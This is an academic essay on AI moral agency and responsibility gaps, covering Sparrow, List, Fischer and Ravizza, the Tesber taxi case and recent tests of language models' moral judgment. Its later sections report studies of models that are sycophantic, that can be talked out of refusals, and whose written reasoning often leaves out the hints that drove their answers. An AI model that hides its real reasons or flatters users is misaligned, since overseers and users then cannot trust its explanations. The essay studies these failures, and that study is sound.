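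Full moral agency would also change how we judge the machine. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) say that we judge ordinary machines and structures by a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that each ought to have, given what greater reliability would cost, how useful the thing is and who bears the risk. If a bridge collapses in a flood that occurs once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money. With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is reliable enough. If a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand, we can't judge it by one patient's hallucinations without knowing how many other patients have them.

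We don't judge people this way. A pathologist who ignores a badly stained slide can't excuse herself by pointing to her low error rate for the year. The lung system couldn't either if it were a moral agent. The patient could then complain about how the system handled her own slide, whereas with the ordinary system she can complain only that it isn't reliable enough or that someone used it badly.

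### Some responsibility or all of it

Simpson and Müller add that the company that sells the malaria drug may owe the patient compensation even though nobody is to blame. Since a harm can leave a gap in blame but not in liability, the claim that a fully responsible machine would close the gap could mean two things. On a weak version, making the machine a full moral agent ensures that someone is responsible for the harm in at least one sense. On a strong version, it ensures that someone is responsible in every sense that the harm warrants.

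*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses something like the weak standard, since it treats finding one responsible person as enough to refute a gap. This standard is too easy to meet. A manufacturer could meet it without changing the machine, by promising to compensate every patient who has a false alarm. The four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe fit the strong standard better, because paying for a car crash does not explain it or show that anyone was at fault.

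The argument above is for the strong version, so its premise about case facts is harder to satisfy. Suppose the blameless lung system harms many patients, and parliament wants to know why the health ministry approved it. The system could explain how it reads slides, but it couldn't answer for the ministry's decision, because it didn't make that decision. If the responsible minister has died and the files are lost, the machine can't supply that answer, whatever its capacities.

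A machine could also bear some kinds of responsibility without being a full moral agent. The table below shows which relations its capacities would let it fill, assuming it has the relevant case facts.

| The machine's capacities | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing and money, but no goals of its own | No | No | No | Yes |
| Goals of its own, but no grasp of moral reasons | Disputed | No | No | Only with legal standing and money |
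| Understands and acts on moral reasons, but cannot suffer or feel guilt | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Only with legal standing and money |
| Full moral agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A machine that pursues its goals regardless of whom it hurts may seem callous, and calling it callous would be a moral judgment of what it values. But perhaps only a being that could have cared can be callous, so it is unclear whether the machine's acts are morally attributable to it. Such a machine could report its goals if asked, but it couldn't justify them to a person it had harmed. Whether a machine that cannot suffer can be held accountable is disputed, because Sparrow, among others, thinks that punishment requires suffering. A machine could be held liable only if a legislature also gave it legal standing.

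### Between tool and moral agent

A machine might acquire these capacities one at a time, and Sparrow's argument about killer robots implies that the stages in between could be worse than either extreme. He describes a range of autonomy. Things with little or no autonomy, such as artillery shells, are at the bottom, and if anyone is responsible for what they do, it is the person who used them. Agents with full moral autonomy are at the top. They are responsible for their own actions, and others can wrong them. The middle range has blurred boundaries. Agents in it have goals of their own, so we can no longer attribute their actions to whoever set them in motion, but they aren't developed enough as moral agents to be responsible themselves.

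Sparrow places child soldiers in this band. The difficulty is that a child makes his own decisions without fully understanding how a punishment would relate to what he did. Unpredictability isn't the problem, since a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow thinks that in practice we tend to treat everyone in the band as if they belonged above or below it, and that children show why this is not always convincing. He can easily imagine machines entering the band from below, but finds it hard to imagine them leaving it at the top.

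If he is right, making machines more autonomous could open a gap before it closed one. Suppose humans stop being responsible for a machine's actions once it reaches a certain level of autonomy, but the machine becomes responsible only at a higher level. Every machine between the two levels would leave a gap. Engineers trying to build a full moral agent would have to pass through this range, and if they got no further, they would have made the problem worse. If the machine became responsible before the humans stopped being responsible, there would be no such range.

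Simpson and Müller agree that agents in the band can leave gaps. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a British toddler, James Bulger. Assuming the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller hold the adults who arm child soldiers responsible for the resulting deaths, however close the children are to full competence. They compare this to driving. Learning to drive is acceptable, but giving a learner the keys and letting her drive alone is negligent, even if she can almost drive.

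This reply works well when someone gives a dangerous task to an agent who is plainly not ready for it, but less well when people had good reason to think the agent was ready. A young driver may pass her test and then cause a crash through an immaturity that no examiner could have detected. A machine that had passed every available test of moral competence might be in the same position, and then neither it nor the people who trusted it would be at fault. Sparrow's band therefore still contains some responsibility gaps, but far fewer than he supposes.

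### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow makes the band wider than this because he assumes that an agent's autonomy excludes anyone else's responsibility. But he states this premise about agents who act on their own ends, and he holds that autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand", so the premise doesn't quite cover the agents in the band. Child soldiers have only limited autonomy and no moral responsibility. To excuse their commanders, he must also assume that even limited autonomy excludes, or at least reduces, other people's responsibility.

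Accomplices, like the officer who encourages a soldier to shoot prisoners, are a problem for the premise even when the agent is a fully autonomous adult. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) quotes a British statute of 1861 under which anyone who helps to bring about an indictable offence is liable to punishment "as a principal offender". Kaiserman wants to abolish this form of liability, and it may well be wrong to punish helpers as severely as the people they help. But someone who knowingly supplies a murderer with a gun surely bears some responsibility, however freely the murderer chose to use it. Sparrow could say that the supplier is responsible only for supplying the gun, not for the death. By the same reasoning, though, a commander would be responsible for sending a dangerous weapon into battle, and that may be enough to give the victims' families someone to hold to account.

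The case of employers is less decisive because it shows only that two parties can be liable for one act, not that both can be to blame. If a delivery driver carelessly injures a cyclist, many legal systems make the employer pay even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer would also be to blame if it had set a schedule that drivers could keep only by speeding. Sparrow's comparison with the parents of grown-up children doesn't help him much, because the children's autonomy isn't the best explanation of why we don't blame their parents. A better explanation is that parents usually have neither the power nor the duty to supervise an adult child. If parents drove their adult daughter to a burglary knowing what she planned, her autonomy would not excuse them.

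Moral blame needn't add up to 100 per cent. If two people push a man off a cliff together, each is fully responsible for his murder. The premise may seem plausible because we picture responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that whatever one agent takes on, the others lose. Courts sometimes do divide it up. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) recounts that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US judge allocated 67 per cent of the blame to BP and most of the rest to a contractor. Percentages make sense in such cases because several companies have to share one bill.

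Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of each, and that it could do the same with autonomous weapons. This would not help if everyone in the chain had acted reasonably, but it does mean that a company or an army could not clear itself merely by showing that its machine was a full moral agent.

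### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the debate about responsibility gaps rests on a confusion, because the idea of such a gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but we can't blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So there could never be a harm for which blame was fitting but impossible.

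This argument fails for machines that are moral agents, which are the machines the closure claim is about. Its definition of a gap requires only that we can't blame a *human*, so we can blame the machine without contradiction. The argument works better against gaps left by ordinary machines, but even there it assumes that "someone ought to be responsible" gives us a reason to blame somebody. The phrase could mean only that it is bad that nobody is responsible, just as we can say that there ought to be a cure for a disease without implying that there is one.

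Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' positive proposal, that we worry about control gaps instead, is more useful. An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. By moral control they mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap because drink has weakened this ability and he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun dazzles her does not. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people. Those who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to prevent control gaps, and if they neglect it, they are indirectly to blame for the resulting harm.

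Making the machine a moral agent is only one of four ways to close a control gap. In the lung case, this would mean a system that understood why a false alarm matters and took care accordingly. A second way is meaningful human control, which here might mean a distant pathologist who understood the system well enough to know when to overrule it. The other two make the machine less dangerous, so it needs less control. Engineers could add a safety barrier, such as a rule that nobody starts treatment without a second test, and a regulator could restrict the system to preliminary screening.

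Moral agency may not be the best of these remedies, since the drunk driver is a moral agent too. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wonder in a footnote whether a machine with full moral agency might suffer from weakness of will, or even have a bad will, and ask, "Should we be worried about killer robots after all?" The lung system that ignored the badly stained slide has this problem. It closes a responsibility gap because it has a control gap. A safety barrier might have protected the patient better, though she would have had nobody to blame if it failed.

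The philosopher Christian List proposes that society should permit artificial agents in high-stakes settings only if they, "or at least their legal representatives", can be responsible for what they do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that legal representatives are already moral agents, so this condition is easy to meet, and that meeting it would not make the machine any safer.

However, they go too far in claiming that a control gap in an artificial agent is always due to a failure by the people behind it. The misleading slides made the lung system riskier than it should have been, but nobody could have discovered the flaw. If that counts as a control gap, nobody is to blame for it, which was the patient's original problem. If it doesn't count, closing control gaps would not have helped her.

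### AI research agents as authors

Scientists and journal editors now face a practical version of this debate, because some AI research agents can plan a study, run the experiments and write the paper with little supervision. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning that relying heavily on these agents may leave no human clearly responsible for errors and fabricated results. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that the agents should not be authors because they are not moral agents. An author has to consent to publication and answer for the work if someone later questions the data. Resnik and colleagues think today's agents can't do this in the required sense because they lack moral understanding and the motivation to act on it, but leave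 open that future systems might have both.

Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who gives an AI agent a project and two weeks later receives a draft paper, which she revises and approves. She may have contributed too little to be an author, and the agent can't be responsible, so the paper may have no eligible author. This is much like a harm that leaves a responsibility gap, since the only one who could answer for the work did hardly any of it. Resnik and colleagues propose that humans take a larger part from the beginning, or at least audit the data or repeat an experiment. Their proposal would give the human the case facts she lacks, instead of adding the missing capacities to the machine as the closure claim suggests.

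Levy (2024) had already objected in *AI Authorship* that many human authors can't take responsibility for their papers either. A specialist in data analysis may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may be unable to check the analysis. If journals accept these people as authors, it seems arbitrary to exclude machines for the same failing. But the failing isn't quite the same, because the specialist has the capacities for responsibility and lacks some of the facts. We can still question her about her own part and blame her if she did it carelessly. Levy also thinks papers should have some human authors for now, which suggests he wants someone to be responsible for the whole paper even if not every author is.

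Separating credit from responsibility might be easier. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper on AI in science, classifies AI contributions as the work of a tool, an assistant, a collaborator or an autonomous discoverer, and matches each to a form of credit. A journal could then record that a machine had made a discovery without implying that the machine could answer for it.

If an AI agent fabricated data, Resnik and colleagues would hold the human scientist responsible, partly because they find it "morally indefensible" that nobody should be. This argument is no more convincing than Copp's similar one about organisations, since the need for a responsible person doesn't show that there is one. Their better reason is that publishing an AI agent's results without reviewing them is reckless. They also concede that we don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for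 a student's misconduct. One reason is that she can reasonably trust a student who understands why fabricating data is wrong. If research agents became full moral agents, scientists could reasonably trust them in the same way. The agent could then take the blame for inventing the data, but the scientist would have a better excuse for not checking it.

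## Whether a machine can act on moral reasons

To earn the trust that a good student earns, a research agent would have to see why inventing data is wrong and act accordingly. Most basically, it would need to have goals. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which function as desires. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue its desires in line with its beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List thinks that animals, robots and companies can meet them too.

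List argues that we have a provisional reason to believe that companies literally have goals. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property, which is also why we believe in gravity. Economists can't make sense of what companies do unless they treat them as agents that pursue profit. By contrast, the pedestrians on a street at this moment aren't an agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing.

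List makes this argument about groups and treats AI as a parallel case. Suppose an AI agent deletes an operator's files. From the explanation "It was trying to free up space and took the folder for a spare copy", she could understand why it did so and predict what it would have done if the disk had been empty, though the explanation could be wrong. An engineer might say that the program can be explained without mentioning goals, by listing its inputs and calculations, but the operator could learn neither of these things from a list of billions of multiplications. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is one. List considers successful prediction only good evidence that something meets the three conditions.

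### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

A fox has goals, but nobody holds it responsible for killing hens. List therefore adds three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. Two are the familiar conditions of knowledge and control. The other is moral agency, the capacity to judge which of one's choices are right or permissible and to respond appropriately to those judgments.

List argues that some companies can already act on moral reasons. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge what they do and get a justification in reply. List borrows Philip Pettit's word for this, "conversable". A fox is not conversable, because we can influence it by building a fence but not by giving it a moral reason. A company, however, may be conversable only because its members are. List replies that a company qualifies if it can respond to reasons as a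 whole, however it manages to. That may be enough for companies, but they are a weaker precedent for machines, which have no human members to do the moral thinking. List accepts that building a conversable machine would be difficult, and does not claim that anyone has done it.

Engineers could try to make a machine act on moral reasons by writing moral rules into it, or by training it on examples of good decisions and letting it extend the pattern to new cases. List imagines a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and damage the mirror of a parked vehicle. Nobody could foresee every such situation, which favours training, but it is easier to check beforehand that a system will obey explicit rules. Today's language models get most of their moral behaviour from training, so it is hard to verify what they will do, as List predicted of trained systems.

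The best-known attempt to make "respond appropriately" precise is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process that actually led to an action, such as deliberation or a compulsion, and ask what that process would have done if there had been good reasons to act differently. They call recognising such reasons receptivity and acting on them reactivity. A responsible agent's process must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. It need not always act on them, as long as there is some possible situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza set the standard for reactivity low because weak-willed people are still responsible for what they do.

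The lung system ignored a badly stained slide because it had a long queue. Suppose it would have asked for another slide if the patient had been due for surgery that afternoon. Then it can react to a moral reason, and its failure to react to this one is no excuse. But if it treated surgery as a reason for caution and chemotherapy as no reason at all, or became careful only when the patient's name began with a vowel, we could no longer understand its choices as responses to reasons, even if many of them were correct.

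Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own, which raises special problems for a machine whose makers chose its values. Otherwise, their account suits machines well, because it concerns how choices vary across cases and not what the agent is made of. It suggests testing whether a machine's choices change when the moral reasons change and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes.

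### Two taxi drivers

A machine might be open to one kind of blame without passing this test. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) compares two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying the traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a lane too narrow to drive around him. Stopping or turning back would take time, and his passengers are deep in conversation, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has the same goal and has learned the same lessons. It detects a man in the lane, registers that nobody is watching, calculates that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so.

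Travis is plainly ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is too, and so is blameworthy in the attributability sense. They rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account, on which we blame people for the quality of their will. The quality of a person's will depends on what she desires intrinsically, or for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an action if an intrinsic desire for something bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good, explains the action. To apply this to Tesber, Altehenger and colleagues need to show that a machine can have intrinsic desires, that Tesber lacks a relevant good one, and that this lack explains what it did.

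Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of desire. On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber is disposed to do whatever it represents as profitable, and no deeper aim explains this disposition. If its representations weren't real beliefs because it can't put them into words, infants and most animals would have no beliefs either. A second theory identifies desires with states that have the function of causing certain behaviour, and a designer can give a machine such states. On the reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder hold, a person desires smiles if seeing a smile tends to set off a learning signal that makes her more likely to repeat what she has just done. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way. The last theory ties desire to feelings such as pleasure, and Altehenger and colleagues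 claim only that nobody can yet rule out machines with feelings.

The reward theory gives less support to claims about language models than to claims about Tesber. On this theory, a desire is part of a working system for learning from rewards. Tesber has such a system, but a model whose weights stay fixed after training does not. The theory therefore implies that a language model might have desires during training but none when people use it. The functionalist theory avoids this odd result, so the case for blaming language models depends more on the functionalist theory.

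Tesber clearly has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, but it is less clear that this lack explains what it did, since not every absence explains an event. A lack of rain can explain why crops failed, but we don't say that they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, an absence explains something only if, in some possibility not too different from how things are, the missing thing is present and makes a difference. A programmer could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill, and Tesber would then have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues argue that no small change could give a dog or a toddler such a sophisticated desire, so dogs and toddlers aren't blameworthy for lacking it.

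This makes Tesber's character depend strangely on how easy it would have been to change. A second taxi that behaved in exactly the same way, but whose hardware left no room for further goals, would be harder to blame than Tesber, though just as indifferent to the man in the road. How much Tesber understands may matter more. If it represents the man only as an obstacle of a certain size, it resembles a driver who thinks he is running over a sack. Calling it ruthless is much more natural if it knows that he is a person who will die. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber "detects a man", but they don't say what that involves.

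They don't claim that Tesber can make moral judgments or have emotions, that it deserves punishment, or that it owes anyone an explanation. They say their argument can't help to close responsibility gaps if the debate is about whom to punish or who must explain. It can help only if the debate is about responsibility in some important sense. Disapproving of Tesber could still let people protest against what it did, show their commitment to the value it ignored, and start a conversation about it. They also say that society would still need strong incentives for safety and schemes to compensate victims.

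Whoever sold a taxi that cares only about profit is to blame, so the example isn't a responsibility gap. In a real gap, the builders would have taken reasonable care to give the taxi a concern for people's lives. If it had acquired that concern but misread the scene, its action would show no ill will, and nothing in its character would call for disapproval. Attributing bad conduct to the machine's character therefore closes a gap only when careful builders have nonetheless produced a callous machine.

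### The right act for the wrong reason

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins the army when his country fights a just war against them. He kills only legitimate targets and obeys every order, but something is still wrong with sending him, because he doesn't act for the reasons that justify the killing.

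Purves and colleagues argue that a machine could not act for moral reasons. On one common view, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire that together cause the action. On another, the agent must take some consideration to count in favour of what it does. They think machines lack the mental states that either view requires. All else being equal, they would therefore prefer soldiers who can act for the right reasons, but they accept that a machine could be so much better at avoiding wrongful killing that it would be right to use it.

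The argument is strongest on the second view. Both List and Altehenger and colleagues give good grounds for thinking that a machine can have something like beliefs and desires, but Tesber doesn't take anything to *count in favour* of running the man over. It just calculates which action is most advantageous. A machine that could weigh the man's life against the delay, and explain why his life mattered more, would come much closer to acting on moral reasons. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, list Purves and colleagues among the many writers who think that moral agency also requires consciousness. They describe the usual reply that we never observe other people's mental states directly and rely on their behaviour when we treat them as moral agents, so we should apply the same standard to machines.

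Behaviour can at least show that someone is acting for the wrong reasons. We could test why Travis stops at red lights by watching him on an empty road where he thinks nobody can see him. We could test the racist soldier by seeing whether he is just as willing to fight an enemy of his own ethnicity. In each case, we separate the good reason from the bad one and see which the person's behaviour follows. Researchers can do the same with a machine, and more easily, because they can run it through thousands of slightly different situations. A system whose choices consistently followed the moral reasons would be unlike Travis, though these tests would not show whether it feels anything.

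### Why sampling is not choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that no such test could show that a language model is responsible, because of how these models work. Keshet holds that responsibility requires the ability to make commitments. To make commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet says language models meet neither condition.

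Keshet explains the first point with a thermometer. When it shows 22°C, the reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer with a wrong reading has malfunctioned, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, because to her, the thought is about a dog. Philosophers call the thermometer's kind of meaning derived intentionality and the person's kind intrinsic intentionality. A language model learns from text which words tend to follow which, and Keshet holds that it never connects them to what they stand for, so any meaning in its output comes from us. Keshet thinks models that also process images rely too heavily on text to be much different.

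The title refers to how a model produces its answers. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then usually picks one at random in line with those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, which may look like the model changing its mind. Keshet replies that randomness doesn't make the model the author of its answers. The same applies to models that write out their reasoning and compare several answers, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

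Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, but this doesn't show that the model makes no choices. The draw is only the last step, and an operator can remove it by always taking the most probable token. Whether the model chooses depends on how it arrives at the probabilities. If it considers a request to hide a cancer diagnosis from a patient and gives nearly all the probability to refusing, that consideration has largely determined the answer before the draw.

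The claim about meaning is stronger, but evidence from inside models counts against part of it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its moves changed. Unlike a thermometer, the model uses its representation to work out what to do next. But Freire and colleagues warn that finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it reliably, and that none of this amounts to understanding in the human sense. The experiment weakens the claim that models learn only patterns among words, but it does not show that the words mean anything to them.

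Keshet also considers Fischer and Ravizza's kind of view and replies that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But electrical and chemical events govern a person's brain, and she may still respond to reasons. Whether a system responds to reasons depends on how its behaviour changes as the reasons change, which a description of its parts doesn't settle. We can test Keshet's best example. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. If models generally behave like this, they have no commitments, whatever their words mean.

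### Whether an optimiser can have limits

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the usual way of training a chatbot produces a system that can follow rules but can't respond to norms. The chatbot first learns to predict text. People then rank its answers, and a second model learns to turn their preferences into a single score. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

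Sarma thinks a being that responds to norms must treat some limits as absolute and be able to stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm. When the instruments contradict each other, the autopilot keeps calculating the best course from bad data, while the pilot feels alarm and stops relying on them. Sarma argues that the alarm can't be the result of more calculation, because a system whose calculations have gone wrong can't rely on them to detect the fault, and a second system added to check the first would have the same problem. A system that maximizes a single score also can't treat any limit as absolute. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction. A very large penalty for lying would only increase the number of points needed to outweigh it. Sarma thinks this is why users can talk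 chatbots out of their refusals, and why chatbots flatter people and invent facts.

Humans also pursue money and status, and evolution shaped them to spread their genes. Sarma answers that evolution selected the mechanisms in our heads, but that these now work by their own logic and don't calculate how many descendants we will have. This is a good answer, but it seems to apply to language models as well. Training adjusts a model's weights to raise a score, but the model typically doesn't compute that score when someone later uses it. It runs the mechanisms that training produced, and we can't tell what those mechanisms do just from knowing that training maximised something. They might make the model firmly refuse to help with certain things.

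Sarma could point out that clever prompts often overcome such refusals. But people also give in to threats and temptation, and Sarma excuses them because they have the *capacity* to stop even when they don't use it. Sarma also says that outside observation can establish that a system lacks this capacity, but never that it has it. If so, it's hard to see why a machine's failures prove that it lacks the capacity when human failures don't.

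Moral agents probably do not need absolute limits, either. Some philosophers think there are acts that nobody may ever do, and others think that a stronger reason can outweigh any moral reason. A doctor who breaks a promise to a colleague to save a patient has weighed one reason against another and responded well to both. Someone who traded honesty for a little popularity would be a bad person, but she would still be a moral agent, and we could blame her.

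Sarma argues that because today's AI can bear no responsibility, the responsibility gap is a "mirage" and all the responsibility stays with humans. This doesn't follow, since the humans may still have good excuses.

### Commitments under pressure

If people can be committed to a norm and still break it, a machine's failures alone can't show that it has no commitments. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, looks for a way to detect commitments without reading a machine's mind, since mind-reading may not be possible for a long time. Fleig-Goldstein proposes that a system is committed to a goal if, and only if, it has a capacity called meta-reflection. Every system works within limits, such as its memory, its time and the information it has. A system with meta-reflection changes its strategy when those limits change, so that it continues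 to do as well as they allow. For example, a chess program that can suddenly look fifty moves ahead instead of five lacks this capacity if it keeps using the rules of thumb it needed before.

A commitment is stronger when fewer conditions would make a person give it up. One vegan eats meat when a restaurant has nothing else, another would do so only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Varying the conditions can also distinguish someone who breaks her own rule from someone whose rule has an exception. With more willpower, a starving vegan would hold out longer if she thinks eating meat is wrong even then, but not if she thinks survival justifies it.

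Fleig-Goldstein concludes that language models already have genuine but limited commitments. When a user told the early model GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often agree and apologise. Its successor GPT-4 stuck to 6, which Fleig-Goldstein counts as a small commitment to getting things right. Some image generators, however, drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when users complained, and then drew another. Failing to improve after repeated correction is worse than the original mistake, because a committed person is ready to accept criticism and do better.

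To be responsible, a machine would need commitments strong enough that it fails only for reasons we can accept. Fleig-Goldstein uses the example of a driver who misses a speed-limit sign to distinguish three kinds of failure by their causes. If she missed it because another car was overtaking dangerously, she has an excuse. If she missed it because she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket. If she missed it because she was drunk, and it happens twice more, she should lose her licence because she isn't competent to drive. We have had a long time to work out how to treat such failures in people. Machines fail in unfamiliar ways, for instance by losing track of information in the middle of a long document, and we haven't decided which of these failures to excuse.

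This works well as a test of how firm a commitment is, but it doesn't show that the commitment is moral. Tesber might find new routes when roads close and use better sensors as soon as it gets them, all for profit, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can be committed to any goal. Even a taxi that avoided pedestrians under every kind of pressure might do so only because accidents are expensive. We would also have to make accidents cheap and see whether it still avoided pedestrians. Meta-reflection therefore needs to be combined with the other test, which separates good reasons from bad.

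### What tests of language models have found

Most early tests of moral ability in language models compared the models' verdicts with people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match human judgments of real dilemmas when people largely agree, but miss the range of opinion when people are divided. Such agreement is weak evidence of moral understanding. Freire and colleagues distinguish performance, which is giving good answers, from competence, which is the ability to identify and weigh what matters morally. They summarise work by Haas and colleagues on why performance doesn't establish competence. A model may have worked out its answer, or it may have reproduced what people wrote about similar cases in its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

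Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add in *Discerning What Matters* that the usual test scenarios already identify the morally important facts, so a model never has to find them. They propose testing five abilities separately: identifying the relevant facts, deciding how much each one matters, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. The first and last come closest to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by recognising reasons, since an agent can't respond to a reason it has overlooked. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) suggests checking whether a model identifies the same moral features when researchers change only details that shouldn't matter, so they don't have to decide whether each answer is correct.

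Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on irrelevant changes, reported in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite them in eleven ways without changing the basic conflict. Four other models, from 2024 and 2025, then judged who was at fault, giving 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten stories. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent range for how often the models' verdicts changed when they judged the same text again. Changing the point of view, such as by telling the story in the third person, altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts.

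Some of these changes may be reasonable. People reveal something about themselves in how they tell a story, and a rewrite in the third person can remove it. Adding a line in which the narrator denies wrongdoing often made the models blame the narrator more, and many human readers would react the same way. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where the instructions appeared, whether the model had to explain itself before giving its verdict, and whether it got any instructions at all. A model reached the same verdict under all three of the set-ups they compared in only 35.7 per cent of cases. The form of a question isn't a moral reason, so these verdicts were partly responses to something other than moral reasons. The models were most unstable where the right answer was least clear, as people might also be.

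In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine leading models in the role of agents that had to decide what to do themselves, rather than judge a stranger's conflict. In one scenario, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene at once, but it has been instructed to wait for approval. Libert and colleagues didn't assume that either choice was right. They wrote five versions of the scenario that differed only in wording, and in each they raised the possible harm in five steps, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school. They ran each combination 100 times. They also tested versions in which everyone involved agreed on what the agent should do. Including two other scenarios, about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about a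 bank's use of data, they ran 10,500 trials per model.

This design covers both parts of the test for reasons-responsiveness. An agent that responds to reasons should make the same choice whatever the wording of the case. As the harm grows, it may keep its choice or switch once, but it shouldn't switch back. It should also choose the better option when everyone agrees which one that is. No model met these standards in all three scenarios. In the worst case, rewording changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points, with the same amount of harm at stake.

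Libert and colleagues infer that such agents are not yet the kind of thing we can meaningfully align with human values. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because the 99-point effect is the largest they found, not a typical one. Their result does show that a model's good behaviour in one version of a case is poor evidence that it was acting on the moral reasons in that case, since its choice may have depended on the wording rather than on the harm to the school. Consistent behaviour across wordings wouldn't prove much either. An agent that always waited for approval would give the same answer under every wording, and would fail only in the versions where everyone wanted it to act.

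*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows that a model can become more consistent without gaining good judgment. The experiment trained a model by having it reward its own moral arguments. Before training, the model changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of difficult dilemmas when the options appeared in the opposite order, and afterwards in only 6.6 per cent. But when given each side's account of the same conflict, it still tended to agree with whichever side gave the account. The rate of this moral sycophancy fell only from 45.3 to 44.0 per cent. The original model, without this training, did better on both measures when given four well-chosen examples. Its verdicts changed with the order in 2.1 per cent of cases, and its sycophancy fell to 26.8 per cent. Randomly chosen examples also made it more consistent, but no less sycophantic.

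The effect of the four examples suggests that poor performance can hide ability, just as a thoughtless person may reason well once someone reminds her what to look for. The examples may instead have shown the model what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Either way, the model didn't use the ability without the examples, and a patient or pedestrian can't rely on someone having supplied the right ones beforehand.

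None of these results shows whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise the possibility that a model's explanation is a rationalisation of a verdict it reached in some other way. Researchers at Anthropic tested something similar in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to ordinary multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, and people often misreport their own motives too, but the finding matters for answerability. If the lung system told the patient that it had flagged her slide because of the shape of certain cells, when it had in fact reacted to a note in her file, she would not have the explanation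 she was owed.

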